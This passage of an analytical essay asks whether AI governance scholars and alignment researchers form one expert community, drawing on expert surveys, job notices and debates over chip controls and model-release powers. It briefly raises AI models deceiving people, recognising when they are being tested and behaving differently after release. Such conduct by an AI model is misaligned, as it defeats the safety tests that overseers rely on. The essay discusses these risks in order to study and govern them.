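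Others doubt how much export controls can do. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that they can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Wessner therefore recommends that the United States combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in its own innovation. His CSIS colleague Emily Harding, by contrast, called for closer scrutiny of chip exports because Chinese companies had obtained and copied leading technology, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026). The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026), judging by its title, also concerns what controls cannot achieve.

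A second dispute is over whether the government should have the power to restrict a model's release. The June 2026 restriction on two Anthropic models had made this a practical question. Supporters say that a company should not judge its own tests. Opponents worry that officials also lack the expertise to judge them, or might use the power to punish a company they dislike. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, favors more public control. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), he wants AI companies' decisions to serve the public interest. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), published in October, he objected that President Trump's accord with AI companies let them define the scope and scale of their own oversight. However, outside oversight need not include the power to block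 a release, so accepting Wheeler's argument would not necessarily settle the dispute.

When asked what Congress should do, Duffy said that the United States leads best through its historical strengths, including openness, due process, accountability and support for innovation. She argued that Americans should know who finances AI. She gave the example of a data centre in Memphis that had harmed people living nearby. Permits to protect them already existed, but the authorities had cut the process short in the rush to build. Wheeler and Duffy both want more accountability, but he is concerned that the companies oversee themselves, while her example was of a government that didn't follow its own rules.

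The third dispute is over cooperation with China. The US and Chinese governments now have a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for reporting incidents. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), an online discussion in November, was about the next steps. Cooperation could go further and include trading chips for concessions or a joint slowdown, which raises the question in the title of a September podcast, Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026). In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds describe a choice between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of controls on chips and computing power. They think a middle path is more likely than either.

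A scholar might support the hotline and oppose both of the larger deals. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 while still competing in nuclear weapons.

| Dispute | Who | Position in 2026 | What the position depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Scissors and Wong, American Enterprise Institute | Washington should stop protecting the loopholes that China exploits | The aim of winning the AI race |
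| Chip export controls | Emily Harding, CSIS, in EconoTimes | Officials should examine chip exports more closely | Whether sales help Chinese firms to catch up |
| Chip export controls | Wessner, CSIS | Targeted controls are worth having, but only alongside investment at home | How much a delay is worth |
| Power over model releases | Wheeler, Brookings | Companies should not define their own oversight | Who should decide in the public's name |
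| Power over model releases | Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations, on the panel Hendrix moderated | Congress should begin with openness, due process and accountability | Whether the government follows the rules it has |
| Cooperation with China | Goujon and Reynolds, Rhodium Group | The choice is between deals and strict enforcement, with a middle path most likely | Outcomes for the United States |

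In its September collection *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* (2026), Brookings asked scholars from across the institution about a question that underlies all three disputes. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* (2025) had advised policymakers and AI researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks while learning to understand the existential one. It also welcomed the shift away from existential risk at that year's AI summit in Paris. A GovAI scholar who works on catastrophic risk could accept the advice to learn about existential risk but would find it hard to agree to spend most of their time on other risks.

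### Different aims, or different estimates?

Some of these people do seem to want different things. Goujon and Reynolds measure each policy by its outcomes for the United States, and Scissors and Wong treat winning the race as the goal. A scholar whose goal is to prevent a global catastrophe would regard an American victory with an unsafe system as a failure. Wheeler asks whether companies make decisions in the public interest, a question that would still arise if the system were safe and China had no AI industry.

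But people who agree about values and causes can also give opposite advice. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 allow a safety level of 0.6 (the lead divided by the enmity). Suppose chip controls raise the lead to 0.4. If enmity stays at 0.5, the safety level can rise to 0.8, and a scholar who expects this will support the controls. If the controls also anger China enough to raise enmity to 0.8, the safety level falls to 0.5, and a scholar who expects that will oppose them. Both scholars want a safe outcome and believe the same theory, and they disagree only about how much the controls would raise enmity.

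Wessner's argument about delay may rest on a similar estimate. Goujon and Reynolds put recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, at the center of the debate over controls. If the United States is a year ahead and both countries' systems double in capability every six months, the American systems are four times as capable and stay that way for as long as the one-year lead lasts. If AI then starts to do the research in the United States and capability there doubles every three months instead, a year later the American systems are 16 times as capable as the Chinese ones. Under steady progress a delay is only a delay, as Wessner says, but recursive self-improvement in one country could turn it into a lasting lead.

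Whether such a speed-up will happen is largely a technical question. A chip-control scholar has to rely on AI researchers for the answer, and two scholars who trust different researchers may seem to hold opposing values.

People on opposite sides of these disputes can also share standards of evidence. Emily Harding said that some policymakers felt misled by the argument that selling chips to China would hold back its domestic industry. Supporters and opponents of sales can both check that prediction against what Chinese chipmakers went on to produce. Economists who disagree about the minimum wage often use the same employment statistics. On Haas's chart, they would count as members of one profession, and a disagreement over one policy would not be enough to show that they were separate communities.

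A stronger test would ask the same people about all three disputes. Suppose 80 scholars each answered yes or no to strict chip controls, a government power to block releases, and a joint slowdown with China, which allows eight possible sets of answers. If opinions divided evenly on each question and the answers were unrelated, about ten scholars would give each set, so any two sets would account for about 20 people. If 60 of the 80 gave one of just two opposite sets, their positions on the three disputes would clearly be linked, and the case for separate communities would be much stronger. The people in the table mostly wrote about one dispute each, so their statements can't show whether their positions are linked in this way. The institutes don't mark the boundaries either, because Wessner and Emily Harding work at the same one.

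A survey that pools policy experts into one group, as LEAP does, may report an average opinion that few of them hold.

### Whom each view describes

The single-community view fits scholars who work on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models. The forum contributor gives Dafoe and Garfinkel as examples. Leung and Anderljung, who wrote about dangerous-capability tests with researchers from the AI companies, are two more, and Plueckebaum's two jobs put him close to this group. These scholars may know things about institutions that alignment researchers don't, but the same fear of catastrophe motivates both, and they often share colleagues.

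The several-communities view fits the wider group that speaks to officials about AI, which includes Scissors and Wong on China, Wessner on semiconductors, Wheeler on regulation, Duffy on openness, and Kak's AI Now. Some of them would not count as governance scholars under a strict definition, because their main subject is trade or industrial policy and AI is one case of it. A stricter definition therefore makes the single-community view look better. But an official considering a bill will hear from all of them, whichever definition researchers use.

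Some people fit both descriptions, such as Toner, who runs CSET and sits on GovAI's board.

The official can use the difference when he counts opinions. Suppose two advisers each get a yes-or-no question right 70% of the time. If they reached their views independently and agree, the chance that they are right is about 84%. If one just repeats the other's view, it is still 70%. So when a GovAI scholar and an alignment researcher who trained through the same programmes both support the deception-test bill, he should count that as rather less than two opinions. If Wheeler also supported it, for his own reasons about who should oversee companies, that would add more.

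## Do governance scholars and technical researchers expect different things from AI?

A group with its own expertise should have its own causal beliefs, in Haas's sense. Such beliefs are hard to observe, so it helps to begin with what each group expects AI to do, how soon, and with how much damage. If governance scholars and alignment researchers gave very different answers, few people would call them one community. Similar answers would be weaker evidence that they are one community, because people can agree about what is coming and still disagree about what to do. For example, epidemiologists and economists may accept the same forecast of pandemic deaths and give a government opposite advice about closing schools.

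### Four groups of experts

The largest comparison comes from LEAP, a monthly survey of experts that began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers.

The policy researchers are the closest thing to a sample of governance scholars. The organisers listed 62 think tanks, or AI programmes within think tanks, and picked five research staff at random from each, adding more where few people replied. The most common employers include RAND, CSET and GovAI, but also Brookings, AI Now and Epoch AI.

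Panellists make forecasts that can be checked later. The median expert expected people to use generative AI in 18% of American work hours by 2030, for example, and self-driving cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips. On many questions, experts give a low, a middle and a high estimate. They earn $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accuracy, which gives them a reason to report what they believe rather than what they would like officials to believe.

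Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the fields. They made 408 comparisons, covering every pair of expert groups on each forecast where one direction clearly meant faster progress. Only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20.

### How much 32 differences can show

Comparing four groups in pairs takes six tests per forecast, so the 408 tests cover 68 forecasts. If all the tests were independent, chance would usually produce between 12 and 29 significant results, and would produce 32 or more only about once in a hundred attempts. With 32 significant results, it would then be reasonable to think that the groups really differ on a few questions.

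But the tests aren't independent. On self-driving cars, each expert gave three estimates for each of two years, so there are six tests for each pair of groups. Somebody who expects many driverless taxis in 2027 will expect many in 2030 as well. If one group includes a few more enthusiasts, several of the six tests can come out significant together. The pairs also share groups, so an unusual set of economists would differ from the computer scientists, the industry staff and the policy researchers.

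In an extreme case, the tests would come in 68 blocks of six, and all six in a block would always give the same result. Chance would still produce about 20 significant results on average, but 10 or 30 would be ordinary and 32 would not be surprising. The real tests probably fall between this case and full independence, so the 32 significant results are weak evidence that the fields differ at all.

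The total also covers all six pairs of groups, only one of which compares policy researchers with computer scientists. Those two groups would differ on five or six of the 68 forecasts if the 32 results were spread evenly across the pairs, or on nearly half if all 32 came from that pair.

A lack of significant differences doesn't prove that two groups agree. With 119 policy researchers and 76 computer scientists, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if a random member of one group gave a higher forecast than a random member of the other at least about 62% of the time, instead of 50%. Experts and the public differed by about this much on self-driving cars in 2030, with the median expert forecasting 20% of trips and the median member of the public 12%. LEAP would probably have detected a gap that large between the fields, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. Murphy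 and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons between expert groups have less statistical power.

LEAP does show convincingly that experts disagree a great deal within their fields. Experts were asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, only one of which had been solved at the time. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. Knowing whether someone works at a think tank or in a computer science department is therefore little help in guessing their forecast.

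Groups can also agree on a mistake. The median expert expected the best AI model to score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. According to the writer Benjamin Todd, models had reached 94% by September 2026. If policy researchers made forecasts similar to those of computer scientists, most people in both groups underestimated progress, and an official who took their agreement as confirmation would have done the same.

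### Most computer scientists are not alignment researchers

A bigger limitation is that LEAP's computer scientists are not a sample of alignment researchers. The organisers looked mainly for computer scientists who were highly cited or whose papers reviewers at two leading conferences had rated highly. The topics for their citation search include reinforcement learning, natural language processing, medical imaging, speech recognition and the use of machine learning to find minerals, but not alignment. The closest topics are explainable AI and the robustness of models against inputs designed to fool them. Some panellists surely work on alignment, but nobody can separate their forecasts from the group's results.

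The organisers do record something close to membership of the AI safety community. They tag panellists as affiliated with effective altruism if the panellists identify with the movement, if they or their employer have had funding from it, or if their work focuses on AI safety or existential risk. The tag applied to 28% of respondents but only 14% of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues gave tagged respondents less weight, the overall forecasts hardly changed.

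Comparing the tagged policy researchers with the tagged computer scientists would come closer to comparing governance scholars with alignment researchers. But if the tag were equally common in every field, there would be about 33 tagged policy researchers and 21 tagged computer scientists, too few to detect anything but a very large difference in what they expect.

Alignment researchers can differ sharply from other people who work on AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for five of the statements. In the table, AGI means AI that does science and engineering research better than the best human scientists.

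| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

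The safety researchers differ sharply from the other groups on the first three statements but not on the last. However, there were very few of them, probably seven, since every average in their column is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11 divided by 7, for instance). Most of them had taken part in a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. If one person had answered 5 instead of 1, the average would have risen by 0.57, about a third of the 1.7 gap between safety researchers and academics on whether people overstate catastrophic risks.

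Field also found that people who knew less about the ideas of alignment research tended to be less worried. Learning about the arguments could make people worry, or people who already worry could be more likely to read them.

The survey had no category for governance scholars, and most of them would not have had the machine-learning background it required. If governance scholars and alignment researchers form a single community, we should expect governance scholars to answer its questions like the safety researchers. Answers like those of the academics would make it hard to argue that the two groups share the same fears.

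### LEAP in 2026

LEAP's more recent surveys are closer to the concerns of both groups. In the April and May survey covered by the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts forecast when AI would outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at an affordable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050.

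The next survey, in May and June, was about catastrophe. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). For a catastrophe directly caused by AI that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median estimate was 2% by 2100 if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progressed rapidly.

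Both summaries give one figure for all experts, so they do not show whether policy researchers worry more or less than computer scientists. The panellists' written reasons are more useful. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow that large, and some expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules first. A governance scholar who has studied how governments responded to earlier disasters ought to be able to judge whether that would happen better than a computer scientist.

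On a question even closer to governance scholars' own subject, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The American restriction on two Anthropic models in June did not count, because Anthropic had already released them. Panellists who expected a restriction early pointed to European enforcement powers that would begin in August and to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough to restrict. Those who expected one later argued that companies' voluntary restraint replaces state action, and that governments usually regulate a product's use rather than its release.

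If the policy researchers agreed with one another on this question and differed from the computer scientists, that would be better evidence of separate expertise than forecasts about driverless taxis. It would still only show what they expect, since a scholar may think a restriction is very likely and also think it is a mistake.

### Two earlier surveys of the safety field

The most direct comparison of the two groups is older and very small. In May 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of highly capable AI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, including staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The first was how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity hadn't done enough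 technical safety research. The second was the same, except that the cause was AI systems failing to do what the people deploying them intended.

Forty-four people replied, with median answers of 20% to the first question and 30% to the second. Among the technical safety researchers who named one of the main research organisations as their employer, 10 of 15 gave an answer above 10% to the first question. Adding the people who worked on governance or strategy makes it 11 of 19, which implies that only one of those four gave an answer above 10%.

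The gap between 67% and 25% could easily be luck. Eleven of the 19 people gave more than 10%. If their answers had nothing to do with their jobs, a group of four would still include at most one of those 11 about 18% of the time (in 686 of the 3,876 possible groups). Two strategy researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute also gave answers very close to 10% on both questions, so a slightly different cut-off might have shrunk the gap or removed it.

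Some respondents gave a much higher answer to the second question than to the first. One gave 20% and 90%, explaining that technical research was necessary but that avoiding disaster would also take a major effort on many other things. Another gave 26% and 66%, because a developer might apply a good solution badly or not at all, and because competition might lead to disaster if safe systems were always less capable. Both believed that much of the danger comes from institutions and would remain even if the research succeeded. We would expect governance scholars to believe the same if they are a separate community. A survey could therefore compare the difference between each person's two answers, rather than the answers themselves. A much larger difference among governance scholars than among alignment researchers would suggest that the two groups disagree about where the danger comes from.

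A survey in August 2020 reached more people but reported the two groups' answers together. The organisers wrote to 135 AI safety and governance researchers at places including CSET and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. In three scenarios, AI systems pursued the wrong goals. In the other two, people used AI to fight a war or misused it in some other way.

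The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, but individual answers were far from even. For every scenario, at least one person gave 70% or more, while nearly two-thirds of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. They were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Most of them presumably feared a catastrophe, since they worked on preventing one, but they disagreed about how it would happen.

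The organisers found only weak correlations between some of the scenarios, which is slight evidence against a clean split between the two fields. If the disagreement had followed that split, with governance scholars worried about war and misuse and technical researchers about misaligned AI, people who gave a high probability to war should have tended to give a high probability to misuse as well. The evidence is slight because each person's answers had to add up to 100%, so a higher figure for war left less for misuse.

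All of this predates ChatGPT, and many of the respondents have probably changed their minds since. By 2020, 69% already thought it less likely that a single hostile system would take over the world than they had in their first year in the field.

### What technical researchers want governments to do

Two people with the same forecast can want different laws, so policy preferences are a more direct test than forecasts. The best recent evidence on the technical side comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits. None is listed as a governance scholar.

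Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They were divided over whether governments or developers should set red lines, limits that would trigger a strong response if an AI system crossed them. Almost all favoured some form of transparency. Their suggestions included that companies should have to report how far they had automated their own research, and should reveal more about models they use internally but do not release.

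The doubts about red lines were mostly practical. A precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, may have little to do with the danger people worry about, but a vague one is hard to enforce. One company researcher thought that checking compliance would be "a nightmare". Others worried that a limit would block useful work if set too early and be useless if set too late. A former company researcher partly defended red lines, comparing them to "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

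A governance scholar might make all of these arguments about enforcement, timing and competition. Technical researchers may already know what governance scholars know, or they may be intelligent people giving opinions on a subject that others have studied properly. Finding out would require asking governance scholars the same questions.

The researcher and the scholar in the dispute over the deception-test bill might both be satisfied with a law that required testing and reporting but did not guarantee the right to release a model that passed. The interviews suggest that many technical researchers would accept such a law, but participants didn't consider that bill or anything very like it.

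The technical researchers interviewed also differed among themselves. Those at the leading companies regularly discussed the possibility of AI improving itself and took it seriously, whereas academics were more sceptical about explosive growth. A survey that compared the average views of technical researchers and governance scholars could miss a larger difference between company and academic researchers.

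The 25 interviewees were not a random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the participants through referrals and through contacts they had made in an alignment training programme. One person devised the categories for the analysis, and an AI model then sorted participants' positions for the charts. The interviews are good evidence that some technical researchers make these arguments, but weak evidence of how many do.

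No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to put the same policy questions to governance scholars and alignment researchers and report their answers separately. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026), one of the nearest studies, surveyed 272 experts. They judged each of 24 risks more than 5% likely to have catastrophic outcomes, and gave the most responsibility for dealing with them to AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. But these answers don't show which policies the experts want, since someone who favours licences and someone who favours voluntary standards could both hold governments responsible. The study also used the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. This helps to find what a group can agree on, but it could shrink the differences that a comparison between fields is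 meant to measure.

### A survey that could settle it

A better survey would first sort people by the main subject of their work and not by their employer, with a separate category for those who do both kinds of work. It would then put the same questions to everyone, and keep forecasts apart from beliefs about causes, and both of them apart from values and votes. For the deception-test bill, the questions might look like this:

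| What it measures | Question |
|---|---|
| Forecast about AI | How likely is it that a company will release a seriously deceptive model by the end of 2028? |
| Belief about the technology | If today's best test misses three deceptive models in ten, how many will the best test miss in two years? |
| Belief about companies | If the bill passes, how likely is it that most companies will drop stronger tests that they now run voluntarily? |
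| Values | How long a delay to a useful model would you accept to cut the chance of releasing a deceptive one from 3% to 1%? |
| Policy | Would you vote for the bill? |

Suppose governance scholars supported the bill much more often than alignment researchers did. Different causal beliefs would be affecting the groups' advice if they also disagreed about how companies would respond, and if the people who expected companies to drop their better tests were the ones who opposed the bill. If the groups differed only on how long a delay they would accept, the disagreement would be about values, and the official would have no reason to treat either group as better informed. If governance scholars had no consistent view about companies and followed alignment researchers on the technology, they would look more like brokers.

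The wording would need care. One of LEAP's first questions was what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which the organisers at first described as a 23% chance of rapid progress. They corrected this after readers pointed out that a forecast of a vote share isn't a probability.

Getting enough responses would be harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 50% support for the bill in one group and 70% in the other, the survey would need about 93 people from each. There were perhaps 300 to 400 governance scholars in the world in 2025, so between a quarter and a third of them would have to answer. The 2020 survey had a response rate of 56%, but Field's had only about 10%. At Field's rate, about 35 governance scholars would answer, enough to detect a gap of about 30 percentage points but not one much smaller.

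The organisers would also have to decide beforehand how small a gap counts as agreement. Even if 93 people in each group responded and the same share of each supported the bill, the true difference could plausibly be as large as 14 points in either direction. They should publish the full spread of answers as well as the averages, in case the policy scholars are split.

LEAP could do most of this. It already pays its panellists, who include policy researchers from GovAI, CSET and RAND. It would need to recruit alignment researchers as a fifth group, and to ask what governments should do as well as what they will do. It couldn't reward accurate answers about what governments should do, because no later event would show who was right. But if the bill became law, it could still reward accurate answers about whether companies would drop their better tests.

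## How the two groups are trained, judge evidence and work together

If governance scholars have causal beliefs of their own, they may have learned them in training. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two groups' degrees, but fellowships and employers publish what they want from applicants, which shows what each group thinks its members must be able to do.

### Getting in

MATS, a full-time research fellowship in Berkeley and London, takes people from both groups. All applicants fill in the same form and take a 20-minute reasoning test. They choose among seven tracks, including empirical research and policy and governance. Those who pass the first stage and want to do empirical research then take one or two assessments of their research taste and technical skill. The coding test takes three to five hours. Applicants to the other six tracks skip these assessments and apply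 directly to mentors.

MATS calls its empirical track the most common way into technical AI safety research, and wants people for that track whose main tool is machine-learning engineering. MATS's *Policy and Governance* asks instead for clear reasoning and writing. Strong candidates for the policy track have come from law, history, journalism, economics and computer science. A fellow on that track might finish with a policy memo or a comment on a draft regulation.

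Other employers separate technical from governance work in much the same way. Anthropic runs a fellowship for technical safety research, and USC Viterbi's *Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) summarises its entry rules for students. GovAI's *Research Scholar*, CSET's *Research Fellow*, CSET's *Research Analyst* (2026) and RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026) are notices for fairly typical governance jobs.

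| Position | Degree or experience | Technical skill |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, technical fellow | Strong technical background, but no PhD, publications or earlier machine-learning work | Fluent Python |
| GovAI, Research Scholar | No educational requirement | Only for those who plan technical research |
| CSET, Research Fellow | Graduate degree or five years' experience | Can read machine-learning papers and pick out what matters for policy |
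| CSET, Research Analyst | Bachelor's degree and two years' research | Familiar with one statistical program, such as R or Python |
| RAND, AI Policy Resident | PhD in a field such as policy, economics or law, or a lower degree with at least three to five years' experience | Understands AI systems and the computing behind them |

Programming is almost the only skill the alignment programmes require. The governance employers mostly want people who understand technical work but don't expect them to do it. Written requirements can differ from practice, though. GovAI has no educational requirement, but it says the most promising candidates typically have a graduate degree or relevant professional experience.

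About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, according to an unsigned analysis of MATS selection (2026) on a separate website. The analysis also found that in three cohorts a coding test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors later rated them, perhaps only because nearly everyone admitted could program well enough. Someone who can't program will still struggle to enter empirical alignment work, however good her ideas.

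Biographies of people admitted to one governance programme show some overlap in the two groups' training. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* describes the 28 people chosen for a fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Eleven of them studied computing, engineering, mathematics or data science. They include only one of the ten senior fellows but ten of the other 18, so technical training may be becoming more common among people entering governance. However, some senior fellows' biographies may leave out old degrees; one senior fellow, a British diplomat, once built neural networks at NASA. At least four of the 28 had taken part in programmes that also train alignment researchers. One of the four, Severin Field, wrote his master's thesis on the inner workings of language models and ran the 2025 survey of people with machine-learning training.

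People also move from policy to technical work. MATS lists senior policymakers switching to technical AI security among its typical applicants. The effective altruism movement's opportunities board includes RAND's *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, a policy research fellowship. Both groups also recruit through people they know. GovAI says recommendations from its network have always been one of its best routes to strong candidates, and the analysis of MATS found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation helped applicants more than any other kind. In a 2025 survey that 123 former MATS fellows chose to answer, 32 credited the programme with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV and 24 with professional connections.

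The two groups therefore select for different skills but draw partly on the same pool of applicants. Cross would expect the shared programmes to make the groups more alike, but the separate tests to give each group its own idea of competence.

### Is the model safe to release?

People trained to run experiments and people trained to write policy memos may also disagree about what counts as proof, for example when a company wants to release a model and an official worries that it will help people attack power grids.

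A technical researcher writes 3,000 requests that a model should refuse, disguised in various ways, and the model refuses them all. If the model complied with one such request in 1,000, it would refuse 3,000 in a row only about 5% of the time (0.999 to the power of 3,000). She can therefore be fairly confident that it complies less often than that, at least with requests like hers. She might also run a benchmark, a standard set of requests already used to test other models, and ask a second team to write its own requests, since attackers won't work from her list.

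A governance scholar might start with who has to prove what. A drug company has to show that a drug is safe before selling it, whereas a shop can sell most household goods until somebody shows that they are dangerous. Suppose the law allows a model to give in to at most one request in 10,000, and the model has refused all 3,000 requests in a test. If the company has to prove that its model meets the limit, 3,000 refusals are too few, and it needs about 30,000. If the government has to prove that the model breaks the limit, it has no failure to point to in the same test, and the company can release the model.

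She would also read the law to find out whether a regulator could demand the extra 27,000 tests and who would pay if the model helped an attacker. No experiment can safely measure how much damage an attack would do, so she might survey people who run power grids.

Comparison with other industries is the weakest of these methods. A scholar who compares AI with nuclear power will probably want strict rules, while one who compares it with office software will want few, and a second team can't rerun the comparison to see who is right. A careful scholar can identify which features of an industry make its rules work and check whether AI has them. Drug approval, for example, relies on the drug staying the same afterwards, but a company may update a model every few weeks. Expert surveys have a different weakness, because experts can agree and still be wrong, as LEAP's forecasts of mathematical ability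 showed.

### Technical standards are unsettled too

Technical alignment researchers haven't agreed on what evidence a safety claim needs, although their methods look firmer than those of governance scholars. Keivan Navaie argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that ordinary AI research rewards good average performance, while alignment researchers have to show that the worst cases won't happen. A model that behaves well 99.9% of the time would do well on most benchmarks, but a safety researcher has to care about the remaining 0.1%.

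In Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers, only four reported worst-case or adversarial results. All four were about attacking models or making them robust, so worst-case testing was their subject rather than a habit of the whole field. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations openly, but only one released enough material to meet his standard of transparency.

Navaie also scored eight influential papers, in four groups, from 0 to 2 on eight principles. Every group scored 0 for full reporting of failures and 0 for keeping a structured account of what remained uncertain. Navaie writes that independent verification also scored near zero, but his table gives it between 0.75 and 1 in three of the four groups, so the practice looks patchy rather than absent. A second person scored only three of the papers.

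Navaie proposes a code of conduct whose strictest rules apply to claims that companies use to justify a release. Independent teams would recheck a randomly chosen share of the more serious claims, so that a laboratory couldn't steer them away from its weakest results. He accepts that nobody has yet shown that papers following the code are more reliable.

Navaie's argument relies heavily on comparisons with aviation, nuclear power and clinical trials, which is the governance scholar's method. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Proving that by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years, so engineers also have to argue from the design. Alignment researchers have no statistics on past failures and no full list of the ways a model can fail, and their systems keep changing. Navaie therefore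 adopts the principle that worse dangers need stronger evidence, but not aviation's numerical target.

*Position* (2026) goes further and argues that testing a model's behaviour cannot verify the safety claims that governance now demands. It classifies Singapore's framework for generative AI and the OECD's recommendation on AI as generally assuming evidence from behaviour, without any inspection of the model's internals. If that argument is right, the 3,000 refusals would not satisfy a strict burden of proof, and neither would 30,000, because a model might behave differently once it is on sale.

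The official therefore can't treat the researcher's evidence as settled and the scholar's as opinion. The researcher has better ways of finding her mistakes than the scholar does, since another team can repeat her tests, but according to Navaie's pilot, other teams seldom do.

### Knowing the language without doing the work

The scholar has to understand the 3,000 refusals to argue about them. She needs what the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans called interactional expertise, which is enough command of a field's language to discuss it well without practising it. They contrasted it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work oneself. In their account, people gain interactional expertise by talking with practitioners over a long time, and reading the field's papers isn't enough.

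Collins, a sociologist, tried this on himself. He had studied the physicists who search for gravitational waves for more than thirty years, and in 2006 he and one of the physicists answered the same questions about the subject. Nine other researchers in the field compared the answers without knowing who had written them. Seven couldn't tell which were Collins's, and two took him for the physicist.

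Some governance scholars clearly meet this standard, because they could do the experiments too. For the rest, the job notices are only a rough guide. CSET wants fellows who can digest the machine-learning literature, but by Collins and Evans's account they would also need to talk to the people who write it to have interactional expertise. RAND comes closer to the standard, since it prefers residents who know enough about software and data analysis to work with engineers. The drafting errors in legal definitions of AI suggest that many people who write the rules have neither kind of knowledge.

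Interactional expertise would let the scholar ask whether any of the 3,000 requests were in other languages, or whether the model could have recognised the test. It probably wouldn't let her spot an error in the code that counted the refusals, so she would depend on another researcher to catch mistakes like that.

Nobody seems to have run Collins's test on governance scholars, though it would be cheap. Scholars and alignment researchers could answer the same technical questions, and other alignment researchers would try to pick out the scholar in each pair. Judges who were guessing would be right about half the time. They would get at least 60 of 100 pairs right only about 3% of the time, so luck would be an unlikely explanation for a score that high.

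The test would reveal more if it also ran the other way, with governance scholars judging answers to questions about how regulators enforce a rule. If the scholars could pass as alignment researchers but the researchers couldn't pass as scholars, there would be good reason to think the scholars know something the researchers don't. If each group could pass as the other, they would look more like a single community.

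### Technical AI governance

Some researchers contribute to both fields. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), an early account of this work, defines technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". Such work can show where rules are needed, help officials choose between them, and make them enforceable. One of the paper's examples is watermarks, hidden signals that mark text or images as AI-made. Policymakers like the idea, but it's unclear whether current methods do what they want.

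Reuel and colleagues distinguish technical AI governance from alignment by its purpose, because it doesn't aim to make a model safer directly. A researcher who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is doing alignment, while one who finds a way for an outsider to confirm that a company has done this training is doing technical AI governance. Both researchers can easily use the same experiment.

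The paper's 33 authors include Garfinkel and Anderljung of GovAI, Trager of Oxford, Casper, and Bengio, so it brings the two groups together. But it is written for technical readers. Its guide to matching problems with researchers' backgrounds covers seven fields, from cryptography to hardware engineering, and does not include law or political science. Reuel and colleagues also warn against relying on technical fixes for social problems, and point out that a chip that reports on illegal training could also report on innocent users.

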